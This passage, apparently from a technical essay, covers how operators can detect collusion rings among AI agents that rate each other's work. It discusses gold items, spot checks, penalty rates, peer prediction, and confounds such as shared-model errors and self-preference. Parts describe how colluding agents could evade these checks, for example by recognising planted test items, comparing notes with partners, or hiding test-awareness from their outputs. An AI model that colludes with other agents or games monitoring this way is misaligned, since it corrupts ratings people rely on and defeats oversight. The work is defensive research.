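Rabinovitz and colleagues describe their limit on false positives as "explicitly protecting innocent collaborations". The limit holds only if the null model is right, which here means that innocent suspects behave like a random group of reviewers. But in practice, suspects usually share a subject or similar standards.

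Suppose a research community is equally likely to be strict or lenient as a group, and the strictness of any two members has a correlation of 0.1. The suppression measure roughly adds up the members' strictness, so for k members the correlation multiplies the variance of that sum by 1 + 0.1(k − 1). If the sums are normally distributed, a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest groups would flag about 9% of honest communities of 20 members and 17% of those with 50.

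The promotion measure has a similar problem. Conferences try to match papers with expert reviewers, so members of a community often review each other's papers, while 20 random ICLR reviewers would write only about 0.6 reviews of each other's papers in total. An honest community that likes its own kind of work could easily have more influence over its own acceptances than almost any random group.

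Geneticists have measured how serious this error can be. To test whether a set of related genes is unusually active in a disease, some methods compare the set with genes outside it. Tarca, Bhatti and Romero (2013), in *A Comparison of Gene Set Analysis Methods*, removed any real effect from 42 datasets by shuffling which samples came from patients. Four of the five methods that used other genes for comparison then gave false positive rates between 4.9% and 37.9%, at a threshold meant to allow 1%. Related genes tend to rise and fall together, so a set can stand out without any link to the disease. The 11 methods that compared people rather than genes had rates between 0.5% and 2.5%.

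The ICLR experiment couldn't have revealed this error. Its false positive rate stayed below 1%, but its honest groups were random samples of reviewers, like the comparison groups. The researchers also ran the full search on data without an injected ring and found no significant group. For that run they had matched reviews to author profiles at random, so the people in a cluster shared keywords but not the standards or preferences that real specialists might share.

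An earlier outcome-based test, from *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020), has more explicit assumptions. It checks whether reviewers rank competing work in ways that help their own, by comparing the benefit to a reviewer's own work with the benefit after shuffling who wrote what. The bound on false positives requires random assignment and honest errors that are unrelated to the reviewer's own work. The second condition fails when a specialist both writes and prefers a certain kind of paper.

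The search adds another source of false positives. To allow for the number of groups examined, Rabinovitz and colleagues compare the final group with the most extreme of 79 random groups, repeat this 200 times, and require a significant result on at least two of the three measures. But the search tries many additions and removals and keeps those that make the group look more suspicious, while the random groups aren't adjusted in this way. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows how large an effect careful selection can have. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI models' answers, removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top model. The method looks for the most influential votes and doesn't assume that anyone cheated. A fairer comparison would run the whole search on many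 honest datasets and record the most suspicious group found in each.

Removing a rater can also change the results even if that rater was impartial. In *DistressBench* (2026), three AI judges assess how well 25 models support people in crisis, and a majority decides whether a model has met each criterion. If one judge is removed, the other two must both agree that a criterion was met, so scores fall. *DistressBench* measures this drop separately for each judge, using 14 models unrelated to any of the three. After adjusting for the drop, it found no sign that judges favour models from their own developer.

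A rating platform needs a similar baseline. Comparing a suspected group with random agents would be much less informative than comparing it with other groups that do the same type of work, review each other as often and run on the same models. A small platform may not have enough such groups.

### Small populations of AI agents

Rings of three to five are far below the sizes at which these measures worked. Suppose the invented platform of 60 agents rewards the 20 with the highest approval rates each month. The ring of five raises its members' expected approval rates by about 2.7 percentage points, but an agent's monthly rate varies by about 14 points through luck. If all agents do work of similar quality, the ring gains only about a third of a winning place a month. Ranking agents on a full year of verdicts reduces the random variation to about four points and increases the gain to about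 1.3 places. Even then, deleting the ratings of an honest group would often make the group lose a place too.

Counting approvals inside the group is much quicker. As calculated earlier, after about a month and a half it could flag a named ring of five whose members approve every partner. The exclusion test misses most of this evidence because it registers an inflated rating only if the rating changes who wins. It is more useful for estimating the harm a ring has done than for finding a small ring.

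A very small population also makes a low p-value harder to reach. Ten agents form only 120 groups of three, so 200 random draws will pick the suspects themselves 1.7 times on average. The p-value falls below 0.01 only if no more than one of the 200 groups matches the suspects' result, so even the most blatant ring of three would go unflagged about half the time. Checking each of the 120 groups once would give a p-value of 1/120 ≈ 0.008 if no other group matched the ring.

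In a small population, a ring large enough to detect may also be large enough to distort the comparison. ICLR had 19 times as many reviewers as DPR, yet the combined test needed rings of similar size on both, 20 and 25 members. This suggests that the number of colluders matters more for detection than their share of the population. On a platform with 60 agents, a ring of 25 would include 42% of them, and it would stand out less because a random comparison group of 25 would contain about ten colluders. Once colluders make up half of the population, their scores become the norm and the honest agents look unusual. A ring of three in a team of four agents exceeds that share.

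Trusted ratings can make up for the lack of an honest majority. Stelmakh and colleagues had 55 students play a ranking game with 20 places, and told them to manipulate their rankings to help themselves. When manipulators filled all 20 places, the researchers' test for manipulation detected them in 1–17% of trials in the first four rounds if it used only the players' rankings. When it also used the true ranking, it detected them in 57–100%. In the last round, after the students learned that their opponents were also manipulating, detection fell to 9% even with the true ranking. The researchers attribute this mostly to an unlucky assignment of players, because the test did much better when they simulated that round with many other assignments. The test looks for manipulation that succeeds, so it could miss players who tried to cheat but gained nothing.

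## Planting known items and spot-checking verdicts

Agents in a group may approve each other's work because they are in a ring or because the work is good. Knowing the true quality of a few pieces of that work often settles the question. An operator can learn this by planting gold items, which are pieces of work whose correct rating the operator knows in advance, or by running spot checks, which are trusted re-evaluations of ordinary work that an agent has already rated.

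### Why the name on the work matters

Suppose an operator takes a sound summary of a contract, changes the payment date so that it contradicts the contract, and sends it to three raters. One is careful, one is careless, and one is a ring member who judges strangers honestly. These are their chances of approving it:

| Rater | Summary credited to a stranger | Summary credited to a partner |
|---|---|---|
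| Careful | 10% | 10% |
| Careless | 90% | 90% |
| Ring member | 10% | 90% |

A planted faulty summary that is anonymous or carries a stranger's name exposes only careless raters. A ring member has no reason to approve a stranger's bad work, so it will score very well on anonymous gold items. To expose the ring, the operator has to make the faulty work appear to come from a suspected partner, or re-evaluate work that the partners really made.

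Platforms that pay people for small tasks mostly use gold questions to counter carelessness. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* studies gold questions that workers can recognise as tests. Testing workers both at the start and regularly afterwards sustained quality better than doing either alone, and warnings and bonuses helped further. A member of an endorsement ring would pass all these tests and still approve its partners.

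Suppose that an agent has a 1% chance of colluding with a particular partner, or odds of 1 to 99. Each time it approves planted faulty work under that partner's name, the odds rise by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. After n approvals they are

9ⁿ/99.

The probability of collusion is about 8% after one approval, 45% after two and 88% after three. A rejection divides the odds by nine, so two approvals and a rejection leave the probability at about 8%.

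This calculation compares the colluder only with careful raters. If another 5% of agents are careless, an agent that gives three approvals has a 16% chance of being a colluder and an 82% chance of being careless. Planting three similar faults under strangers' names can distinguish the two. If the agent rejects all three, the probability of collusion rises back to 88%.

The calculation also assumes that an honest rater's mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for AI raters. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), 12 language models judged hardware code without running it. When three of the models judged each piece five times, 93–94% of pieces got the same verdict every time. A rater that overlooks one wrong payment date will probably overlook the next. If three items contain the same fault, and an honest rater either always or never notices it, three approvals raise the probability of collusion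 only to about 7%. The planted faults should therefore be of different kinds.

Gold items credited to partners are practical only for testing agents already under suspicion. The invented platform's 60 agents form 3,540 ordered pairs. Testing every pair with three items each would take 10,620 planted items, but the whole platform produces only 720 verdicts a month. A suspected group of five has 20 ordered pairs, so testing it takes 60 items.

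### Making a gold item

1. Take ordinary work from the platform that nobody has published, and make two copies. Put one fault in the first and leave the second sound.
2. Have two trusted reviewers confirm independently that the first copy is faulty and the second is not.
3. Try both copies on raters known to be honest that use the same models and instructions as the suspects. Keep the item if about 90% of them judge it correctly.
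4. Send it through the normal channel, in the usual format and at a usual time.
5. Credit some faulty items to partners and others, equally difficult, to strangers.
6. Retire an item once any member of a suspected group has seen it.

The third step matters because AI raters differ so much. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI review systems on 30 scientific papers injected with 357 errors, and used clean copies to measure false alarms. The errors were of four types and had three levels, from subtle to blatant. The systems detected between 1% and 81% of them. Detection rates for three leading models with the same one-sentence prompt differed by about 50 percentage points. Giving one coding agent more detailed instructions raised its detection rate by 32 points on astrophysics papers and 39 on machine-learning papers. An operator therefore can't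 take the 10% in the example from someone else's test, and has to measure it again whenever a model or prompt changes.

A planted fault is nearly useless for detecting collusion if honest raters often miss it. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers with one planted reasoning error each, and the best system mentioned the error in 27% of them. If honest raters approved the other 73%, three approvals would raise a 1% suspicion of collusion to less than 2%. Deletions also make poor gold items. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first set was too easy for the models, so he made later versions harder, partly by deleting text. The best system found 71 of the final 100, and the seven that every system missed were all deletions.

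The known answer can be wrong. Mahmud's collection at first included six supposedly faulty pieces of code that did the same thing as the correct versions and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six out of 120 accounted for half of the faults that the models seemed to miss. On a rating platform, a mistake like this would make an honest approval look like a favour. The majority verdict of other raters isn't a safe source for the answer either. Song, Liu and Zhang point out in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* that most methods for inferring true answers from many workers assume the workers are independent and fail when workers collude.

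Sound copies are necessary because some raters that catch faulty work also reject a lot of correct work. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the faulty code in Mahmud's test, but it also rejected 58.8% of the correct code. If the test had included only faulty code, GPT-4.1 would have looked like one of the best reviewers.

Planted faults should also look like ordinary ones. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into 257 conference papers. People who read a sample of 50 found that 34% didn't fit with the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. Teo and colleagues also warn that a reviewer could find the original online and compare the two versions, which is why the first step starts from unpublished work.

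### Planted faults are easier to catch than real ones

Even well-made planted faults probably make AI reviewers look more accurate than they are. Mahmud compared automatic edits, such as a swapped operator, with faults that language models had made while writing the same 42 pieces of code. The 12 reviewers missed 9 of 504 planted faults and 28 of 504 real ones. They rejected correct versions at similar rates in the two tests, 21% and 22%.

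*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports a larger gap for software that answers questions by querying a database and withholds answers it isn't confident in. Checks by a language model led the software to withhold 70–90% of answers with planted errors, but it also withheld more than a third of unchanged correct answers. It withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced by itself. Some of this gap may come from differences in the kinds of error rather than from the planting.

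A comparison between partners and strangers is still valid despite the difference if both sides use planted faults. The difference matters if an operator uses error rates from gold items to interpret mistakes in real work. If honest raters approve 10% of planted faults but 30% of natural ones, three approvals of a partner's naturally faulty work give a 21% probability of collusion, whereas using the 10% rate would give 88%.

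### What planted work does to an agent's record

Crediting faulty work to B can harm B, who may be innocent. B normally receives 12 verdicts a month, of which about 7.2 are approvals. Adding three planted faulty items under B's name lowers B's expected approval rate from 60% to 50% if honest raters judge them, but raises it to about 66% if ring partners do.

The operator should mark each planted item in a private log before sending it, and exclude the rater's verdict on it from B's score from the start. Correcting the score later is worse, because other agents may already have used it to choose whom to work with. Only the chosen rater should see the item. After the test, the operator should tell the rater that B didn't make the work, since an AI agent may have saved a note that B is unreliable. The operator should also check any decisions the rater made about B in the meantime. None of this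 would work on a public blockchain, such as those that carry ERC-8004 ratings, because a withdrawn rating stays visible in its history. A platform's terms should say that it may run such tests, because they put an agent's name on work that agent didn't do.

A more basic weakness is that a ring member who receives odd work under B's name can ask B whether it is genuine, and B will say no. If the platform hides authors' names, members may recognise each other's work by titles they have shared in advance, as in the ring Littman described, and a planted item's title would not be among them.

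Using B's own mistakes avoids both problems. A trusted reviewer finds three faulty pieces in B's recent work, and the operator assigns them to the suspected partners and to some comparison raters. B really made the work, so it will pass any check between partners, and the verdicts can count normally. But the operator has to wait for B to make mistakes and must control who judges what.

Another option is to give two copies of a suspected agent the same faulty work, credited to a partner in one case and a stranger in the other. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tests for prestige bias in a similar way, by planting errors in manuscripts and crediting some of the manuscripts to authors at highly ranked institutions. *Agents-as-Peers* found that a name can affect honest raters too, so the stranger should have about the same reputation as the partner.

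### Re-checking real verdicts

A spot check needs no invented work, and raters can't recognise it in advance if the operator chooses what to re-check after the verdicts are in. The procedure is:

1. Draw some verdicts at random from the whole platform. If there are suspects, draw extra verdicts on partners' work and an equal number by the same raters on outsiders' work.
2. Remove the names and the original verdicts, and send the work to a trusted reviewer.
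3. Send any work on which the reviewer disagrees with the rater to a second reviewer.
4. Compare how often the reviewers overturn approvals of partners' work with how often they overturn approvals of outsiders' work.

If a platform re-checks 5% of verdicts, a ring member who gives 20 false approvals gets caught at least once with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

This assumes that the reviewer notices every fault. If it notices 80% of them, the probability falls to 56%.

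On the invented platform, random checks are an inefficient way to find a ring. Suppose that 37.5% of the work is faulty, and that honest raters approve 10% of faulty work and 90% of sound work, which gives the usual approval rate of 60%. The ring of five gives its members about 1.5 false approvals a month, so it takes 13 months to give 20. Over that time the operator re-checks about 470 verdicts and has a 64% chance of catching at least one of the 20. Honest raters make about 27 false approvals a month, so roughly 18 of every 19 false approvals found by the checks are theirs.

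Spot checks are much more efficient for a named group. The five suspects exchange about eight verdicts in two months, about three of them on faulty work. If they approved all three faulty pieces, the probability that honest raters would have done the same is 0.1³ = 0.001. Unlike the approval counts in earlier examples, this result can't be explained by the suspects doing good work, because the reviewer has found all three pieces to be faulty.

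The reviewer must be more accurate than the raters, especially on sound work. The models in Mahmud's comparison rejected 22% of sound work on average. If the operator uses an AI reviewer with that error rate, about three quarters of the "false approvals" it finds on this platform will be its own mistakes. Even at 1.8%, the best rate in that test, about a fifth would be. Comparing partners with outsiders reduces the effect of these mistakes, since the reviewer should make similar ones on both.

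Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, suggest making the chance of a check depend on the rating, and *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) takes up the idea. In the example, checking 5% of verdicts means 36 checks a month. Using all 36 on the 432 approvals raises the checking rate for approvals to 8.3%, and the chance of catching at least one of 20 false approvals from 64% to 82%. However, members could then reject outsiders' good work without risk, so a platform should still check some rejections.

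### How the penalty depends on the checking rate

Suppose a false approval is worth G to a ring member, counting both the expected return favour and the effort saved by not reading the work. If the platform re-checks a share p of verdicts and takes L from anyone it catches, the false approval doesn't pay when pL > G, so the penalty has to be greater than

L = G/p.

| Verdicts re-checked | Chance of catching at least one of 20 false approvals | Smallest penalty that deters |
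|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 100 G |
| 5% | 64% | 20 G |
| 10% | 88% | 10 G |
| 20% | 99% | 5 G |

Rare checks with heavy penalties deter a ring as effectively as frequent checks with light ones, but they treat honest raters worse. An honest agent on the platform judges 4.5 faulty pieces a month and wrongly approves 0.45 of them. At a 20% checking rate, it would lose 5 G about once every 11 months. At a 1% rate, it would lose 100 G about once in 18 years, so a few unlucky agents would take a large loss for mistakes that everyone makes.

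A penalty also can't exceed what the agent has to lose. If the worst the platform can do is close an account, and replacing the account costs as much as 30 false approvals are worth, the platform has to check at least 1 in 30 verdicts (3.3%). Where operators can create new agents in minutes for almost nothing, even the highest checking rate the platform can afford may be too low unless agents also put down a deposit.

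### Paying raters for agreement

Trusted reviews cost money, so peer prediction is designed to work without them. It rewards raters according to how their reports compare with other raters' reports. The simplest version rewards two raters when their verdicts on the same work match. If everyone else reads the work and reports honestly, each rater has the best chance of matching by doing the same.

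Gao and colleagues show why this can fail. Raters also see features that cost nothing to observe and reveal nothing about quality, such as an essay's length. They can agree on those instead. In this invented example, half of the work is faulty, half of it is long, and length has nothing to do with quality. Reading a piece costs 0.10 points and gives the right verdict 90% of the time. The table shows what each rater earns per verdict:

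| What earns the reward | Both read the work | Both approve whatever is long |
|---|---|---|
| Matching verdicts | 0.82 − 0.10 = 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Matching more often than chance | 0.32 − 0.10 = 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Matching a trusted reviewer more often than chance | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0 |

The second row subtracts the share of matches expected by chance, here 50%. This works against raters who approve everything, since they would be expected to match 100% of the time, but not against raters who go by length, whose verdicts vary from piece to piece and still always match. Gao and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any scheme that uses only the raters' reports and doesn't require the operator to know in advance how honest verdicts are distributed, there are situations in which every rater earns more by reporting an irrelevant feature that is easy to check.

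They then compare two ways of using a few trusted reviews. One checks some verdicts and pays for agreement between raters on the rest. The other checks some verdicts and pays a fixed amount for the rest. Surprisingly, the second never needs more checks for any of the general-purpose schemes they examined, under conditions they consider natural. The minimum checking rate for the fixed payment is

p = (cost of reading)/(extra reward for reading when a check happens).

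In the example this is 0.10/0.40 = 25%. If the platform pays raters for agreeing more often than chance on unchecked verdicts, it has to check at least 48% before both raters are better off reading than going by length. Making all rewards ten times larger lowers the 25% to 2.5%, but the 48% only to about 33%. Paying for agreement raises the share that has to be checked because the checks have to outweigh what raters earn from the shortcut.

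The guarantee for plain spot checks may not hold for an endorsement ring. In Gao and colleagues' model, a rater earns only what the scheme pays it, while a ring member also expects a favour from its partner. The extra reward for honesty therefore has to outweigh that favour as well as the effort of reading. Paying for agreement would also help the ring directly, because if A and B both approve C's bad work, the platform pays them for matching.

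### Workers who share answers

Crowdsourcing workers often collude to save effort. KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen (2014), in *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing*, studied groups in which one worker rates products and the others copy the ratings with small changes. They had ratings of 20 products by 123 people, 36 of whom later admitted to colluding, in about six groups of two to 11. Such admissions are rare, and they make the data more realistic than data with injected rings.

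The method subtracts each product's average rating and measures how similarly two people deviate from the averages. It flags any pair with a cosine similarity above 0.85. On the real data it had a recall of 94.7% and a precision of 85.7%, so about one in seven of the people it flagged had not admitted to colluding, though some of them may have done so.

Copying also distorted the results, though unintentionally. It shifted the average rating by at least 5.3% for half of the products, and by up to 17.9%. Counting each detected group as a single rater reduced the largest shift to 2.9%. A platform could use the same correction to limit suspected agents' influence without removing them while it investigates.

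The method needs no gold items, but KhudaBukhsh and colleagues limit it to matters of opinion. When work is either right or wrong, accurate raters agree and so look like copiers, as do honest AI agents that run on the same model. The method also can't show an exchange of favours, because the workers in the study had no stake in the products they rated.

Workers can also cooperate to find the gold questions. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini built a browser plug-in that sends information about each task to a shared server. The attack relies on the requester having a limited number of gold questions, which therefore recur across workers in ways that ordinary tasks don't. It still worked when the requester varied the questions at random or generated them automatically. When Checco and colleagues warned workers about a gold question in the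 experiment, the workers spent more time on it without neglecting the rest, so overall work quality went up.

A ring would have no such side benefit, since its members would reject a partner's planted work and approve the partner's real work. AI agents can compare the items they receive even more easily than people with a plug-in. If each of five members gets one gold item a month from a pool of 50, there is a 19% chance that two of them get the same item in the first month, and a repeat is practically certain within six months. Ordinary work doesn't come back months later, so a repeat would reveal that the item was planted.

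### Whether AI raters recognise a test

An AI rater may be able to recognise a planted item without help from partners. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, note that Claude 3 Opus once guessed that someone had inserted an out-of-place sentence "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". They asked 12 newer models to judge which of 746 records of AI activity came from tests and which came from ordinary use. Given one record of each kind, the models rated the test record as more test-like 76–89% of the time.

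A ring member with that ability could make the method much less effective. Suppose it recognises 80% of planted items but also mistakes 20% of ordinary work for a test, and judges honestly whenever it suspects one. It would then approve planted faults under a partner's name only 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of the time. It would approve three out of three less than 2% of the time, and even then the probability of collusion would reach only 15%, compared with 88% before. The ring would lose little, because the member would withhold undeserved favours on only about a fifth of its partners' real work.

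Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit because the models were told to look for tests and might not do so unprompted. The records came from benchmarks, chats and coding sessions, so models could find it harder or easier to recognise one planted review among ordinary ones.

An operator can't rely on agents to say when they suspect a test. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on models that don't reason in writing before answering. Those models mentioned that they were being tested in less than 1% of cases, though their behavior didn't clearly suggest they were unaware of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined could be used to tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. A model can therefore represent this difference internally without mentioning it in its messages or notes.

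The style of a planted item may also matter. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, every model rated the records produced by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like ordinary use, and differences between the models that produced the records explained 11% of the variation in scores. An operator could give the test away by having one model write a faulty piece and crediting it to an agent that runs on another. Before using a set of planted items, the operator can mix them with ordinary work and ask trusted copies of the suspects' models to pick them out. If the copies do much better than chance, the items need revision.

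## Telling collusion from shared taste and shared models

Gold items and spot checks show whether an agent approves its partner's faulty work, but two agents can approve each other's faulty work without colluding. If both run on the same model, they may misread a contract clause in the same way, and each will then accept the other's misreading as correct. Two agents may also have the same idea of what good work looks like.

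Homophily is the tendency of similar agents to associate with and favour each other without any agreement to do so. Shared-model correlation is similarity in AI raters' judgements that arises because they run on the same or related models. Either can produce many mutual endorsements in an endorsement graph.

### Terse summaries and long ones

Suppose half the agents on a platform write terse summaries of contracts and the other half write long ones. Each agent approves 90% of the work in its own style and 30% of the work in the other style, for an average of 60%. No agent knows who has approved its work.

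If B approves A's work, the probability that the two share a style is 0.5 × 0.9/0.6 = 75%. A will therefore approve B's work with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75%.

If B rejects A's work, the same calculation gives 37.5%. An investigator who knows nothing about the styles would see agents approving twice as often when the other agent had approved them as when it hadn't. Fitting the p1 model would give an e^δ of 5, which looks like a strong habit of returning favours.

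Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that this problem has no general statistical solution. When hidden traits affect both whom people befriend and how they behave, a friend's past behaviour predicts a person's present behaviour even if the friend had no influence, because it carries information about the traits they share. Observing more people or allowing the traits to change over time doesn't help.

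The direction of an apparent effect doesn't prove influence either. Other researchers had hoped to use one-sided friendships to detect influence. If A names B as a friend but B doesn't name A, influence should run mainly from B to A, whereas shared traits should seemingly work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who never influenced each other, and in about 77% of 5,000 runs the estimates still leaned in the direction that influence would produce. An investigator who infers influence because A's approvals follow B's, but not the reverse, could be making the same mistake. Both agents may also be reacting to the same event, such as an update to a model they share.

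Ratings alone can therefore rule out chance, but they can't prove an exchange unless the investigator can rule out a shared trait on other grounds. Shalizi and Thomas describe several methods that help distinguish the two. One is to measure the trait. In the example, once the operator records each agent's style, B's approval of A no longer helps predict A's approval of B, because A approves 90% of B's work if they share a style and 30% if they don't. Another is to find a comparison agent that is as similar to A as B is but can't influence A.

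They also suggest calculating the strongest pattern that homophily could produce by itself. If honest agents never approve more than 90% of any kind of work, the probability that an honest group gives 60 approvals out of 60 is at most 0.9⁶⁰ ≈ 0.002, however similar its members' tastes. A platform's operator can also run experiments, which people who study friendships rarely can.

### Models that make the same mistakes

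*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In multiple-choice tests of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models chose wrong answers at random. In a second dataset of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. In that dataset, a shared base architecture added 7.6 percentage points to the rate and a shared developer added 6.6. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

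A third dataset is closer to a rating platform. Twenty models scored how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and the researchers compared their scores with human scores. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies correlated at about 0.65.

A rater that judges work by comparing it with the answer it would have given will approve errors it shares. Suppose A fails half of the tasks that B fails, and makes the same mistake as B on 60% of the tasks they both fail. A will then approve 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of B's faulty work. An unrelated rater that fails 20% of those tasks, and makes B's mistake in a third of those failures, will approve about 7%. In the earlier spot check, three approvals of partners' faulty work had a probability of 0.001. With a 30% approval rate, the probability would be 0.3³ = 0.027.

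Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, particularly those from its own developer. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the link between model similarity and judges' scores. Nine models judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama did better when the same questions were multiple-choice, getting 51% right compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen.

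Their measure of similarity builds on an older one,

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement),

where two models agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, k = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this by treating different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model gave to each answer. For every judge, more similar models got higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this was because the judges were good models and resembled other good models. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65.

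### Agreeing with a rater or favouring an author

Agents with similar models may rate other agents' work alike, and they may also favour each other's work. If C and D run on the same model and both approve E's work, neither has endorsed the other. But if A approves B's work more readily because they share a model, B may well do the same for A.

Besides looking like copiers in tests for copied ratings, similar raters make a consensus look stronger than it is. Five raters whose errors correlate at 0.65 reduce random error only as much as

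5/(1 + 4 × 0.65) ≈ 1.4

independent raters would. Favour between similar authors misleads methods that count returned approvals.

The two effects can also hide a ring. If most other raters of B's work run on B's model, they will inflate B's average too, and A's undeserved approvals will look normal.

### How much models favour their own answers

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own output over that of other models or people. A model can show it without recognising the output as its own, as *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) points out. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of the self-preference of capable models was deserved, because their own answers were better.

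Even a model that prefers its own wrong answer may not be showing favouritism, because a model that fails a question will often be bad at judging anyone's answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with a control that replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning, only 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B gave its own wrong answers a 48% chance and other models' a slightly higher one. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control.

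The models in that study are mostly from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones still favour their own answers on an open-ended task. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers with the models' names removed. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

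These results conflict less than they seem to, because Roytburg and colleagues kept the judge fixed and changed the author, while Ansari and colleagues kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. In the second test, a judge that shares the author's standards will show a gap even if it would favour any other answer written to those standards just as much. The medical answers also had no agreed answer key, and doctors had not finished reviewing them.

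Endorsement rings concern favour between different agents, so the most relevant result comes from judges that never rated their own output. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, with each family represented by a large and a small model. The obvious way to measure family bias is to ask whether Qwen judges prefer Qwen answers to other answers. By that measure, Qwen had a bias of 16 points and Yi had almost none. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, the two biases were the same:

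| Answers by | Wins with judges from the same family | Wins with other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

Judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points. Controlling for human ratings of quality didn't reduce the effect. Familiarity is a likely contributor, since each word (or part of a word) was about twice as predictable to judges in their own family's answers as in other answers. Including predictability in the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove causation.

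### Favour that follows a label

Agents can also favour their own kind because of a name, regardless of the quality of the work. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families in games where they had to agree on a leader or on whom to remove. The rules did not reward agents for siding with their own family. The researchers grouped the agents by who followed whose votes, then scored how well the groups matched the families, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

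| Labels the agents saw | Match in leader game | Match in removal game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True model families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled model families | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

With shuffled labels, the scores measure how well the groups matched the false families, so agents were siding with others that shared their label but ran on different models. Replacing family names with colours had a similar effect.

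A shared group label can also make wrong answers more persuasive. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched to it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another. Groups called "blue" and "green" were enough to produce the effect. Most of the effect disappeared when the models reasoned in writing before answering.

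By contrast, names hardly mattered to the medical judges. On the 200 questions that Ansari and colleagues tested both ways, judges favoured their own answers by 1.24 places without names and 1.15 with them. Names may have mattered less here because the medical judges read eight full answers, while agents choosing a leader had little except the label and a few messages. If so, labels should matter most on platforms where raters barely read the work.

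Experiments with labels may not predict how agents behave when favouritism leaves them worse off. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) notes that, in several earlier studies, agents made one choice, with nothing to lose, about peers they had never dealt with.

### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

A platform can use five tests to distinguish between shared taste, favour for a label, and an exchange between particular partners. The last test has two rows in this table because an operator can replace either the partner or the partner's model.

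| Test | Shared taste or model | Favour for a label | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with other same-model pairs | same approval rate | same rate, if those pairs see the label | higher rate among partners |
| Control for quality | same-model strangers also approve the faulty work | strangers with the same label also approve it | mainly partners approve it |
| Hide the author | no change | favour disappears | favour disappears, unless partners recognise each other |
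| Assign raters at random | favour remains | favour remains while labels are visible | favour remains, with fewer chances to give it |
| New partner on the same model | newcomer gets the same favour | newcomer gets it if it has the label | newcomer gets ordinary treatment |
| Same partner on a different model | favour falls | favour follows the label | favour stays |

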